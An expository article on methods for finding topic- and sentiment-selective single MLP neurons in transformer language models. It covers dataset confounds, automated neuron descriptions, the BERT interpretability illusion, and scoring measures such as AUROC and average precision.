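# Topic and sentiment selectivity of single neurons in transformer language models

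## What it means for a neuron to respond to a topic or a sentiment

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks with a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for every word or piece of a word in the text. Some neurons output large numbers mainly on text about one subject, such as a particular sport, and others mainly on text with one emotional tone, such as praise or complaint. The best-known early example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, in an older type of network.

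A neuron that tracks praise would be useful to someone studying the model, who could watch it, or switch it off and see what changes. Whether "praise" is the right label for a neuron depends on what a neuron is and on what "responding" means.

### How a neuron gets its number

Transformers read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Where a word is split depends more on spelling and spacing than on meaning. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues observed in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space, but otherwise it is split into "Har" and "vard".

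The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that vector. The running sum at a token's position is called the residual stream. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which contains the neurons, then processes each position separately and adds its own result. So a neuron can respond to football at the word "match" only because attention has already brought information from earlier words such as "striker" or "penalty" to that position. The neuron cannot respond to later text, so it may stay inactive through the opening words of a football report until a word indicates the topic.

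Write r for the residual stream at one position, after a routine rescaling. The simplest kind of neuron then does this:

activation = f(w_in · r)

contribution = activation × w_out

Here w_in and w_out are vectors of the same length as r, fixed once training ends. The dot product w_in · r is large when r points the same way as w_in. The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function f to the dot product. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some models also add a constant before applying f. With r = (2, −1, 0.5) and w_in = (1, 0, 2), the dot product is 3, and ReLU leaves it at 3. If w_out is (0, 0.5, −1), the neuron adds (0, 1.5, −3) to the residual stream. If the first entry of r were −2 instead, the dot product would be −1, the activation would be zero, and the neuron would add nothing.

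*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the output of the MLP layer as the sum of these contributions. Each neuron therefore has one vector it reads with and one it writes with, and the two can differ. A neuron may fire on text about football and add a vector that has little to do with football vocabulary. Many recent models use gated neurons, which have a second reading vector, but these neurons still read and write with separate vectors.

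Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B, an open model of modest size, gives each of the 36 layers 12,288 neurons, for a total of 442,368. Testing every one is possible. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports forcing each neuron's activation up and then down while asking the model a single question, which took 1,891,603 replies, counting retries. That is too many to read by hand, so most searches for topic or sentiment neurons begin by scoring the neurons.

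### Why look at these units

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, so one could equally ask which of its 4,096 coordinates increases on angry text. The reason to prefer MLP neurons concerns the coordinate axes.

Suppose a network only multiplied its input x by two matrices, giving x W₁ W₂. If we rotate the intermediate result x W₁ by a rotation matrix O and undo the rotation in the next step, the output x W₁ O Oᵀ W₂ is the same, but each intermediate coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. Nothing made the old coordinates special, so there was no reason to expect any one of them to mean something on its own. The residual stream is roughly in this position, since layers read from it and write to it through matrix multiplications.

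An activation function that acts on each number separately breaks the rotational symmetry. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, and the activation function is ReLU. The outputs are 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become √2 and 0, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Because the rotation changes the result, the layer has a preferred set of axes, called a privileged basis, and those axes are its neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that these axes make concepts more likely to line up with neurons but do not guarantee it.

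There is evidence that the axes matter in trained models, though none of it concerns topics or sentiment. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons recognised compound words such as "social security" better than random mixtures of neurons from the same layer did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that suffice to make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. The sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP layer's output, where the w_out vectors have already mixed the neurons' activations.

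In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to twenty times those of any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary, as theory suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model and ruled out two other explanations. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no special axes in models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does no such rescaling. A residual-stream coordinate that stands out may therefore be a by-product of training rather than a unit of meaning.

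Here, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP layer, read after the activation function f. Gurnee and colleagues and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) use the word this way, but other papers differ. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component, so the output of each layer of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 768 neurons, which are residual-stream coordinates. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also counts units from attention layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses MLP units but reads them before the activation function. With ReLU, two passages can then have different readings, such as −1 and −5, even though the neuron outputs zero for both.

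### Words, topics, sentiments and emotions

A neuron with token-level selectivity responds to particular words or short sequences of them, while a neuron with concept-level selectivity responds across many different words as long as the passage is about the relevant concept. For example, a neuron for the word "goal" and a neuron for football may both fire on "She scored the winning goal", so a researcher who tested them only on match reports could easily mistake one for the other. Only the word neuron would fire on "Our goal is to cut costs", and only the football neuron would fire on "The keeper tipped the corner over the bar".

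*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that the most common kind of neuron fires almost only on one word or part of a word, but many others fire on coherent topics or contexts. First guesses about which kind a neuron is are often wrong. For example, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, including athletes' names, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to text about Canada.

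Selectivity is a comparison, so a large activation alone does not establish it. A neuron that activates equally strongly on football reports and recipes is not selective for football. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) divides the reading of a concept into a set of texts shown to the model and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. Changing either the texts or the rule may change which neurons are listed as "football neurons".

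Topic is what a text is about, and sentiment is how the text evaluates it. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats them as separate hidden variables behind a text, each with its own set of values that people can interpret. They can vary independently, since a reviewer can praise or criticize either a film or a soup, but in ordinary text they are often correlated. Writing about funerals or food poisoning, for example, is rarely positive. If a sample doesn't control for topic, a neuron that responds more strongly to negative passages may be responding to illness rather than sentiment.

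Emotion overlaps with sentiment but is distinct from it. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, a model's internal states for anger and fear fall at one end of an axis that has happiness and excitement at the other. That axis is close to what most people mean by positive and negative sentiment, but a neuron that separates anger from fear is responding to a difference the axis does not capture. A text can also report an emotion without evaluating anything, as in "My grandmother was afraid of thunder." The literature does not always distinguish emotion from sentiment. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces the idea of emotion neurons to the sentiment neuron of 2017, which tracked whether a review was favourable, not whether its writer was angry or afraid.

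### More concepts than neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron in a very small model that fires on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", presumably the start of "Covenant". What counts as unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. They suggest that a neuron firing on knives, forks and spoons has one meaning with several facets, while one firing on dice and poetry is polysemantic, but they concede that nobody has a formal definition. A football neuron that fires on players, stadiums and transfer fees would presumably count as monosemantic. Researchers still disagree about how polysemantic neurons are. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations can be quite uniform in meaning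 while its broader range is much more mixed.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Elhage and colleagues illustrated the idea by training a tiny network to store five features in two numbers. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then partly overlaps with its neighbours, but this causes little error because rare features seldom occur together.

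A direction is a weighted combination of units that represents a concept. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one unit. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fire on "social security" and on many other things, but their sum identifies the phrase almost perfectly. Likewise, a layer could have a clear direction for a sentiment even if no single neuron in it represents that sentiment.

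Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find such directions without deciding beforehand what to look for. This second network learns to copy a layer's activations through a middle layer of its own, which is usually much wider and in which only a few units may be active at a time. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains the hope that each unit in the middle layer will be interpretable even where the model's own neurons are not.

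### Four claims in one label

Calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" can involve up to four separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the weakest sense, a neuron responds to a sentiment if it fires on text with that sentiment. A researcher can check this by comparing the neuron's activations on favourable and unfavourable passages.

Saying that a neuron fires only on a given topic is a much stronger claim than saying that it fires on that topic. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seems to detect French, but they don't claim to have proved that it detects only French. It also fires on French names in text that is not French, and ruling out other rare triggers would require defining what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens. Sentiment should be even harder, because "a devastating performance" may be praise and sarcasm can reverse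 the apparent sentiment of a sentence.

A separate claim is that the model uses the neuron. Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods which match activations to labels, or train a classifier on activations, find neurons that carry information about a concept without showing that those neurons affect the model's predictions. Later layers might not use the information. Testing this requires intervening on the neuron, for instance by holding its activation at zero (ablation) and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting the relevant text.

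Last, calling a neuron "the sentiment neuron" may suggest that no other neuron tracks sentiment. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a single French neuron in a model with about 12,000 neurons, the prediction error on French text rose by 8 per cent. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one raised it by 0.2 per cent. Other neurons in the larger model may also have been tracking French, or that model may have relied less on the ablated neuron, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which. The same ambiguity applies to any ablation with a small effect. A search that keeps only the best-scoring neuron for a concept may also miss others that carry the same information, which makes the neuron look more unusual than it is.

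## Choosing and reading the texts

A researcher looking for topic or sentiment neurons can start with a concept, such as football or praise, collect text labelled for that concept, and look for neurons whose activations follow the labels. Or they can start with a neuron, run the model on a large unlabelled corpus, and try to work out what the passages that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. Either way, the choice of texts limits what the search can find. Finding a cricket neuron requires text about cricket, but the corpus also needs other topics, because many neurons would look like cricket neurons if it contained only cricket reports.

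### Labelled text and what it confounds

The easiest way to label a text by topic is to use its source. The Pile, a public training corpus, combines many sources. Gurnee and colleagues took passages from nine of them, including Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts, court documents, US patents and the emails of the energy company Enron, and labelled each passage by its source. They also used Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages, and GitHub files in nine programming languages.

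Labels like these combine several properties. A patent differs from an email in subject, layout, sentence length and stock phrases, and a neuron that separates the two may be responding to any of these. Europarl speeches, by contrast, are very alike in style and subject. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on them may have learned a style or a topic instead of a language. A "French" neuron found with Europarl might fire only on French parliamentary speech. The researchers started each passage at a random point in its document because the opening often reveals the speaker's country. For code, they skipped the first 50 tokens, which tend to contain licences and other boilerplate. This helped little with HTML and XML files, which contain a lot of ordinary prose, and accuracy was lowest on those two.

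News collections sorted into sections such as sport, business and world affairs come closer to topics in the everyday sense. However, sports reports contain many scores and surnames, so a neuron that responds to either could be mistaken for a sport neuron.

Film and product reviews are the obvious source of texts for sentiment because they come with star ratings. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* also lists collections of beer, hotel and restaurant reviews with human labels, some of them for separate aspects of the product. Reviews confound sentiment with what people praise and complain about. Unfavourable product reviews mention refunds and broken parts more often than favourable ones, so a neuron that responds to mentions of refunds would look like a neuron for negative sentiment. Film reviews also describe the plot, so a very favourable review of a war film may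 consist largely of grim events.

Tweets cover more subjects, but some collections take their labels from the writers' emoticons rather than from readers' judgements. GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments, has human labels for 27 emotions plus a neutral category. Its comments are short, and a single word can reveal the label. Comments labelled as gratitude, for example, tend to contain "thanks", so a neuron that responds to that word would score well on gratitude.

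### Negative examples

A labelled set also needs texts without the concept, and the choice of these negative examples determines what a high score means. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a politician neuron, with politicians' names as the positive examples. If the negative examples are other people's names, a neuron that fires on anything political, including "The Democratic Party", will score as well as a politician neuron. If the negative examples are random tokens, very few will concern people, so a neuron that fires on any person will score well too. Including both other people's names and political text that names no politician would help distinguish a politician neuron from these two.

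Random negatives can hide a neuron's other triggers, even ones closely related to the concept. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to lower the score.

Negatives that all resemble the concept cannot show whether a neuron also fires on unrelated text. To find neurons for compound words such as "social security", the same team used 2,000 passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. Many neurons separated the compound from these negatives almost perfectly, but on a wider corpus they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Likewise, a football set whose negatives are all about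 other sports could not reveal that a "football neuron" also fires on tax law.

It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of negatives. Where a concept had a natural opposite, such as numerators and denominators in mathematical text, Gurnee and colleagues drew half of the negatives from the opposite and half at random. For praise, the negatives would be half complaints and half ordinary text. The complaints would reveal a neuron that fires on any strong opinion, and the ordinary text would reveal one that fires on everything except complaints.

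### From tokens to one number per text

Labels usually apply to a whole text, but a neuron has a separate activation on every token. To get one value per text, researchers can take the mean activation, the maximum or the value on the last token, and the choice affects which neurons look selective.

Suppose a passage about football has eight tokens, one of which is "goal". A football neuron has an activation of 1 on every token, while a neuron for the word "goal" has an activation of 8 on that token and 0 on the others. Both have a mean activation of 1, so the mean does not distinguish the topic neuron from the word neuron. Their maximum activations are 1 and 8, so the word neuron ranks higher by maximum. On the last token, the football neuron has an activation of 1 and the word neuron has 0, unless that token is "goal".

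Gurnee and colleagues used the mean activation for languages and sources, but point out that it cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. They therefore went back to the neurons they had found and recorded their activations on every token. The mean can also hide responses in gated models, where activations can be strongly negative as well as positive. A neuron with an activation of 3 on one token and −3 on another averages zero, the same as a neuron that responded to neither.

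A neuron's maximum activation over a text depends on one token, which may have nothing to do with the label. Longer texts have more chances to contain such a token, so passages should be of equal length. The activation at the last token can reflect the whole passage, since attention can bring earlier information to that position, but it misses any neuron that responded earlier and then stopped. The last token is also often a full stop.

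Sometimes the concept suggests which tokens to read. For people's occupations, Gurnee and colleagues read activations only on surname tokens, because first names are correlated with properties such as gender. They also used each name at most three times, so that a neuron that responds to one famous politician could not be mistaken for one that responds to politicians in general.

### Holding the event fixed

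If the favourable and unfavourable texts in a set are about different things, no choice of token can fix the problem. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, avoided this by having GPT-4o write matched texts. They began with short, neutral descriptions of everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome on the same point. In one, a restaurant changes a reservation time on a Monday. In the favourable version it tells everyone clearly, and in the unfavourable version the message is confusing and people wait longer.

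GPT-4o then wrote each event and outcome in eight ways. Four differ in tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and four in audience (specialists, the general public, children, peers). Of 300 events, 221 had a complete set of acceptable versions, which gives 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts, most of them a sentence or two long. The content was meant to stay fixed across versions, so the team dropped a ninth kind, text for decision-makers, because GPT-4o kept adding risks, priorities or next steps that were not part of the event.

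Du and colleagues studied directions in the residual stream and found that sentiment does not reduce to a single one. The same texts would suit a search for neurons. For event s written in style u, let a(s, u, +) be the neuron's activation on the favourable version, reduced to one number, and a(s, u, −) its activation on the unfavourable version. The quantity of interest is then

difference = a(s, u, +) − a(s, u, −)

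A restaurant neuron responds about equally to both versions, so the difference between its responses is close to zero. The same is true of a neuron for formal language, because both versions are formal. The enthusiastic texts are especially useful because half of them describe bad outcomes, so a neuron for excitement should respond to both versions.

Some confounds remain in the pairs. The two versions must differ in some words, and a neuron that responds to delays would separate the restaurant pair without representing sentiment. It should fail to separate pairs about events where nobody waits, so the difference in activation needs to keep the same sign across many events. For the same reason, researchers should keep all versions of an event together when they divide the texts into a set for choosing neurons and a set for testing them. Du and colleagues divided theirs this way, with 155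 events for training, 33 for development and 33 for testing.

One person checked 80 pairs of texts and found the intended style, event and sentiment in all of them. GPT-4o mini agreed in 92.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the question. Both checks were small and covered only synthetic prose from a single model. The texts state their outcomes plainly, so they cannot show how a neuron responds to sarcasm.

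### Starting from the neuron

With labelled sets, researchers can only find neurons for concepts that someone thought to label. Reading a neuron's top-activating texts can reveal concepts nobody expected. Neuroscope, a website Neel Nanda built in 2022, has a page for every neuron in a range of GPT-style models, with the 20 passages that most strongly activated that neuron. One unexpected example is a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on the word "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on arts-and-crafts blogs.

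Twenty passages are a tiny sample, though, and they show only the neuron's strongest activations. Gurnee and colleagues found in 300 million tokens of text that the neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" also responds to many other phrases. When they looked at the top 20 passages from 10 billion tokens, the neuron fired in the middle of German words beginning with "Schönhe" in 16 of them. Someone who had seen only those 20 passages would have concluded that the neuron responds to one piece of German vocabulary.

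### Descriptions written by a language model

Several hundred thousand neurons with 20 passages each are too many for people to read, so researchers have used language models to do it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) reports the first large attempt, by Steven Bills and colleagues, on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. A language model then predicted the activation on each token of some text, using only the explanation and the text. Each explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

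Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The great majority scored poorly, and human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts with a concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence.

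A year later, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They cut a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text into short passages, then ranked the passages for each neuron by its highest activation on any token. A model wrote 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, and a second model, trained to predict activations, picked the best. Having many candidates mattered a great deal. Among five candidates for one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored 0.86.

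On a subset of neurons that people also described by hand, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The test for each neuron used its 20 top passages from held-out text and 5 random ones, so a high score mostly means that a description predicts the neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

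They also described the positive and negative poles separately. One neuron's most negative activations fell on text about the Pacific Northwest of the United States, while its most positive ones involved the word "east", as in "brews from the east coast". Reading only one pole would have missed one of these patterns, and could likewise miss half the behavior of a neuron that is positive on praise and negative on complaints.

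Both projects gave each neuron, or each pole, a single description, which suits a neuron with one meaning but not one that fires on both football and tax law. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), allowed for several meanings by changing which texts the describing model reads. They ranked passages of 512 tokens by mean activation and took 1,000 spread evenly through the top 1 per cent, rather than only the highest. They clustered these by similarity into five groups, and a language model described each group from the 20 passages with the highest activation. Ranking long passages by their mean should favour neurons that respond to a whole topic, whereas ranking short ones by their maximum, as Choi and colleagues did, should favour neurons that respond to particular words.

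Kopf and colleagues scored a description of a neuron by having a language model write 10 texts that fit the description, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one, so 0.5 is chance. They also counted how often the fitting texts had the higher average activation.

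| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL: AUROC | GPT-2 XL: higher average | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 65% | – | – |
| Choi and colleagues | – | – | 0.59 | 63% |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 66% | 0.52 | 51% |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 92% | 0.71 | 82% |

The high scores in the last row are for the best of PRISM's five descriptions, chosen after scoring, while the earlier methods had only one each. On average, PRISM's descriptions were about as good as OpenAI's on GPT-2 XL and close to chance on Llama. If all five described real triggers of the neuron, the average should be well above chance too. Some of the five probably describe passages that were similar for other reasons.

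*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Neuroscope) lets the number of descriptions for each neuron vary. GPT-4o first writes a deliberately broad account of what activates the neuron, then splits it into separate conditions. An algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds, with eight new candidates in each round. A model that predicts activations scores each candidate by correlation, as in the earlier work.

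The rewriting raised average scores across four layers of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52. Final scores in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B were 0.55–0.66. The Llama neurons had about five descriptions each, and the others had a little over two. These figures cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. Neurons for uncommon topics are rarely active, so this selection probably leaves out many topic-selective neurons.

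A neuron with several descriptions does not always have several concepts. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues' method produced one description, US towns with universities, such as Corvallis and Fort Collins. NeuronScope produced three: the word "Rolla" (the name of one such town), towns known for an institution or event, and populated places anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, so the three descriptions differ in breadth but do not show that the neuron has more than one concept.

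*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* points out another weakness of scores based on predicted activations. The model that makes the predictions is itself opaque, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at guessing patterns as well as the quality of the description.

### One neuron, three meanings

All these methods depend on strongly activating texts from a particular corpus, and a different corpus can give a completely different answer. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. Their "neurons" were residual-stream coordinates, read from BERT's final output at a marker that stands for the whole sentence.

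The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, and any one of these patterns alone would have supported a confident label. In the Quora questions, the sentences were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering set, most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

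To find out how common this was, the team had two annotators look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets, 82 per cent of the random-direction sets and 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

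Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten sentences often come from one small neighbourhood and share a subject, even if that subject does not become more common along the direction as a whole. Third, people readily see patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56 per cent of sets, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per set.

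Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons. In the Quora collection, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. But removing them, or even the furthest 10 per cent, did not eliminate the illusion.

Some associations between neurons and words held in all four collections. The team divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. It did for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9 per cent in all four. The 1.9 per cent is far more than chance would produce, but most associations found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

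Random directions did as well as BERT's coordinates, as one would expect if the coordinates had no special status. This result applies less directly to MLP neurons, whose axes are more likely to be meaningful. But lists of top passages can still mislead for MLP neurons, as with the German word fragments in Gurnee and colleagues' example, which came from one. The risk is greatest in a narrow corpus. If all the texts are film reviews, any neuron's top passages will be about films, and many will express a strong opinion.

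### Sampling that reduces the problem

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed a version of this advice by drawing top texts from the Pile, with each set containing passages from at least two of the Pile's sources. It concedes that the list could still mislead if a neuron's strongest activations all occur in one kind of text. A separate list for each source is safer than one pooled list, because the source with the highest activations can't crowd out the others. For a supposed French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking the top passages from sources expected to contain little French. For a praise neuron, the equivalent sources might be patents or source code.

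It also helps to mix in sets of random passages without telling the reader which sets are random. If the reader finds "film criticism" in those too, the pattern comes from the corpus rather than the neuron.

Finally, the sample should include more than the neuron's strongest activations. PRISM's 1,000 passages are more varied than the top 20, but they all come from the top 1 per cent. When Kopf and colleagues divided the neurons' activations into quarters by strength, the descriptions scored about as well as usual on the strongest quarter and worse on the other three. Sampling passages from every level of activation would show whether a football neuron's moderate activations also occur on football, or on something that doesn't appear in the top passages.

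## Scoring how selective a neuron is

Given a set of labelled texts and one number per text for each neuron, a researcher can use a formula to score and rank the neurons. Common scores measure different properties, so they can rank different neurons highest.

A small example shows how these scores differ. A neuron has activations of 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.2 on four favourable reviews and 2.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 on four unfavourable ones. It seems to respond to praise, with two exceptions: a weak activation on one favourable review (0.2) and a strong one on an unfavourable review (2.0). Below, "positives" are the texts with the property of interest, here the favourable reviews, and "negatives" are the others.

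### Differences between averages

The simplest score subtracts one average from the other:

mean difference = mean activation on positives − mean activation on negatives

For the reviews, the difference is 1.9 − 0.625 = 1.275. A large negative value is also informative because it means the neuron's activation is lower on praise, so a search should usually rank neurons by the absolute difference. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) extended the score to properties with more than two values by adding up the differences between every pair of class averages. For texts about sport, business and politics, a high sum would identify a neuron whose activation varies with topic, but the researcher would still have to check which topic activates it most.

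The mean difference depends on a neuron's scale. If all eight activations were ten times larger, the difference would be 12.75, though the neuron would separate the reviews no better. Sajjad and colleagues note that the spread of activations varies strikingly from layer to layer, and they recommend rescaling each neuron to the same mean and spread before any comparison. Otherwise a search over the whole model may return mostly neurons from the layers with the largest activations. A closely related remedy is to divide by the spread within the two classes:

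standardised difference = mean difference / s

Here s is the standard deviation within each class, pooled across the two classes. It is about 1.09 for the reviews, so the standardised difference is about 1.2.

One extreme text can also dominate an average. A second neuron might have activations of 9.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 on the favourable reviews and 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on the unfavourable ones. Its mean difference is 1.925, which is higher than the first neuron's, but without the 9.0 review it responds more to unfavourable reviews than to favourable ones. Standardising the difference reduces it to about 0.6.

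### Scores based on order

Other scores use only the order of the activations. AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which Kopf and colleagues used to score descriptions, comes from comparing every pair of one positive and one negative text:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive text has the higher activation + half the ties) / all pairs

The example has 16 pairs. The favourable reviews with activations of 3.1 and 2.4 each score higher than all four unfavourable ones, the review at 1.9 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Chance is again 0.5, and a value near 0 means the neuron separates the classes well but in the opposite direction. The second neuron, with its one large activation, has an AUROC of 5/16, or 0.31.

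Average precision puts more weight on the top of the list. Sort the texts from highest activation to lowest, stop at each positive text, and note what share of the texts so far are positive. Then take the mean of those shares:

average precision = (1 / number of positives) × sum of the shares

The sorted reviews are favourable, favourable, unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable and unfavourable. The shares of favourable reviews from the top of the list down to each favourable one are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, and their mean is about 0.85. If the unfavourable review with an activation of 2.0 had one of 4.0 instead, it would come first, and AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.69 and average precision from 0.85 to 0.65. Average precision therefore suits a researcher who cares most about what the strongest activations mean. In a large set, an unselective neuron's average precision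 is close to the share of positives rather than fixed at 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is poor when half the texts are positive and impressive when one in a hundred is.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used average precision to look for "expert units". They took each unit's maximum activation over a sentence and scored it against 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and as many negative ones where available. In GPT-2 Large they searched 414,720 units. Fewer than half were hidden units of MLP layers, and the rest came from attention and from the vectors that layers add to the residual stream.

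The concepts were word senses, and a neuron's score depended on which negative sentences were used. For 1,344 concepts, the positive sentences used a keyword in one meaning and the negative sentences did not contain it, so a neuron that detected the word in any meaning could score perfectly. In GPT-2 Large, 202 of these concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997. For the other 297 concepts, the negative sentences used the same keyword in a different meaning, and only 10 had a unit that reached 0.985.

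In 2026, *Psychological Concept Neurons* applied the same score to five personality traits, but it searched only the hidden units of MLP layers and used each unit's value at the last token of a questionnaire statement instead of the maximum. Both studies measured MLP units before the activation function.

### Information and firing rates

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

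mutual information = H(label) − H(label, given the activation)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, H(label) is 1 bit. Suppose we record only whether the activation is above 1. Three of the four reviews with activations above 1 are favourable, and so is one of the other four, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty in either case. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

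Unlike the scores so far, mutual information does not require positives to have higher activations. For example, a gated neuron might have activations of 3, 3, −3 and −3 on favourable reviews and 0 on all unfavourable ones. Its mean difference is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, but the activation determines the label, so the mutual information is a full bit. However, mutual information is harder to estimate when activations vary continuously. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it from each activation's nearest neighbours, which took about a hundred times as long as comparing means.

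Researchers who study languages often use a score based on how frequently a neuron fires. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, counted a neuron as firing on a token when its activation was above zero. In gated models they checked only the gated half of the neuron, before its multiplication by the second reading. For each language k, let p_k be the share of tokens on which the neuron fires. Then

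q_k = p_k / (sum of p over all languages)

entropy = −(sum of q_k × log q_k)

The entropy is lowest when a neuron fires on only one language and highest when it fires equally often on all of them. Tang and colleagues kept the neurons in the lowest 1 per cent. They added a second condition because a neuron that fired on one French token and nothing else would have an entropy of zero. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they tested, a neuron also had to fire on more than 51.5 per cent of the tokens of at least one language.

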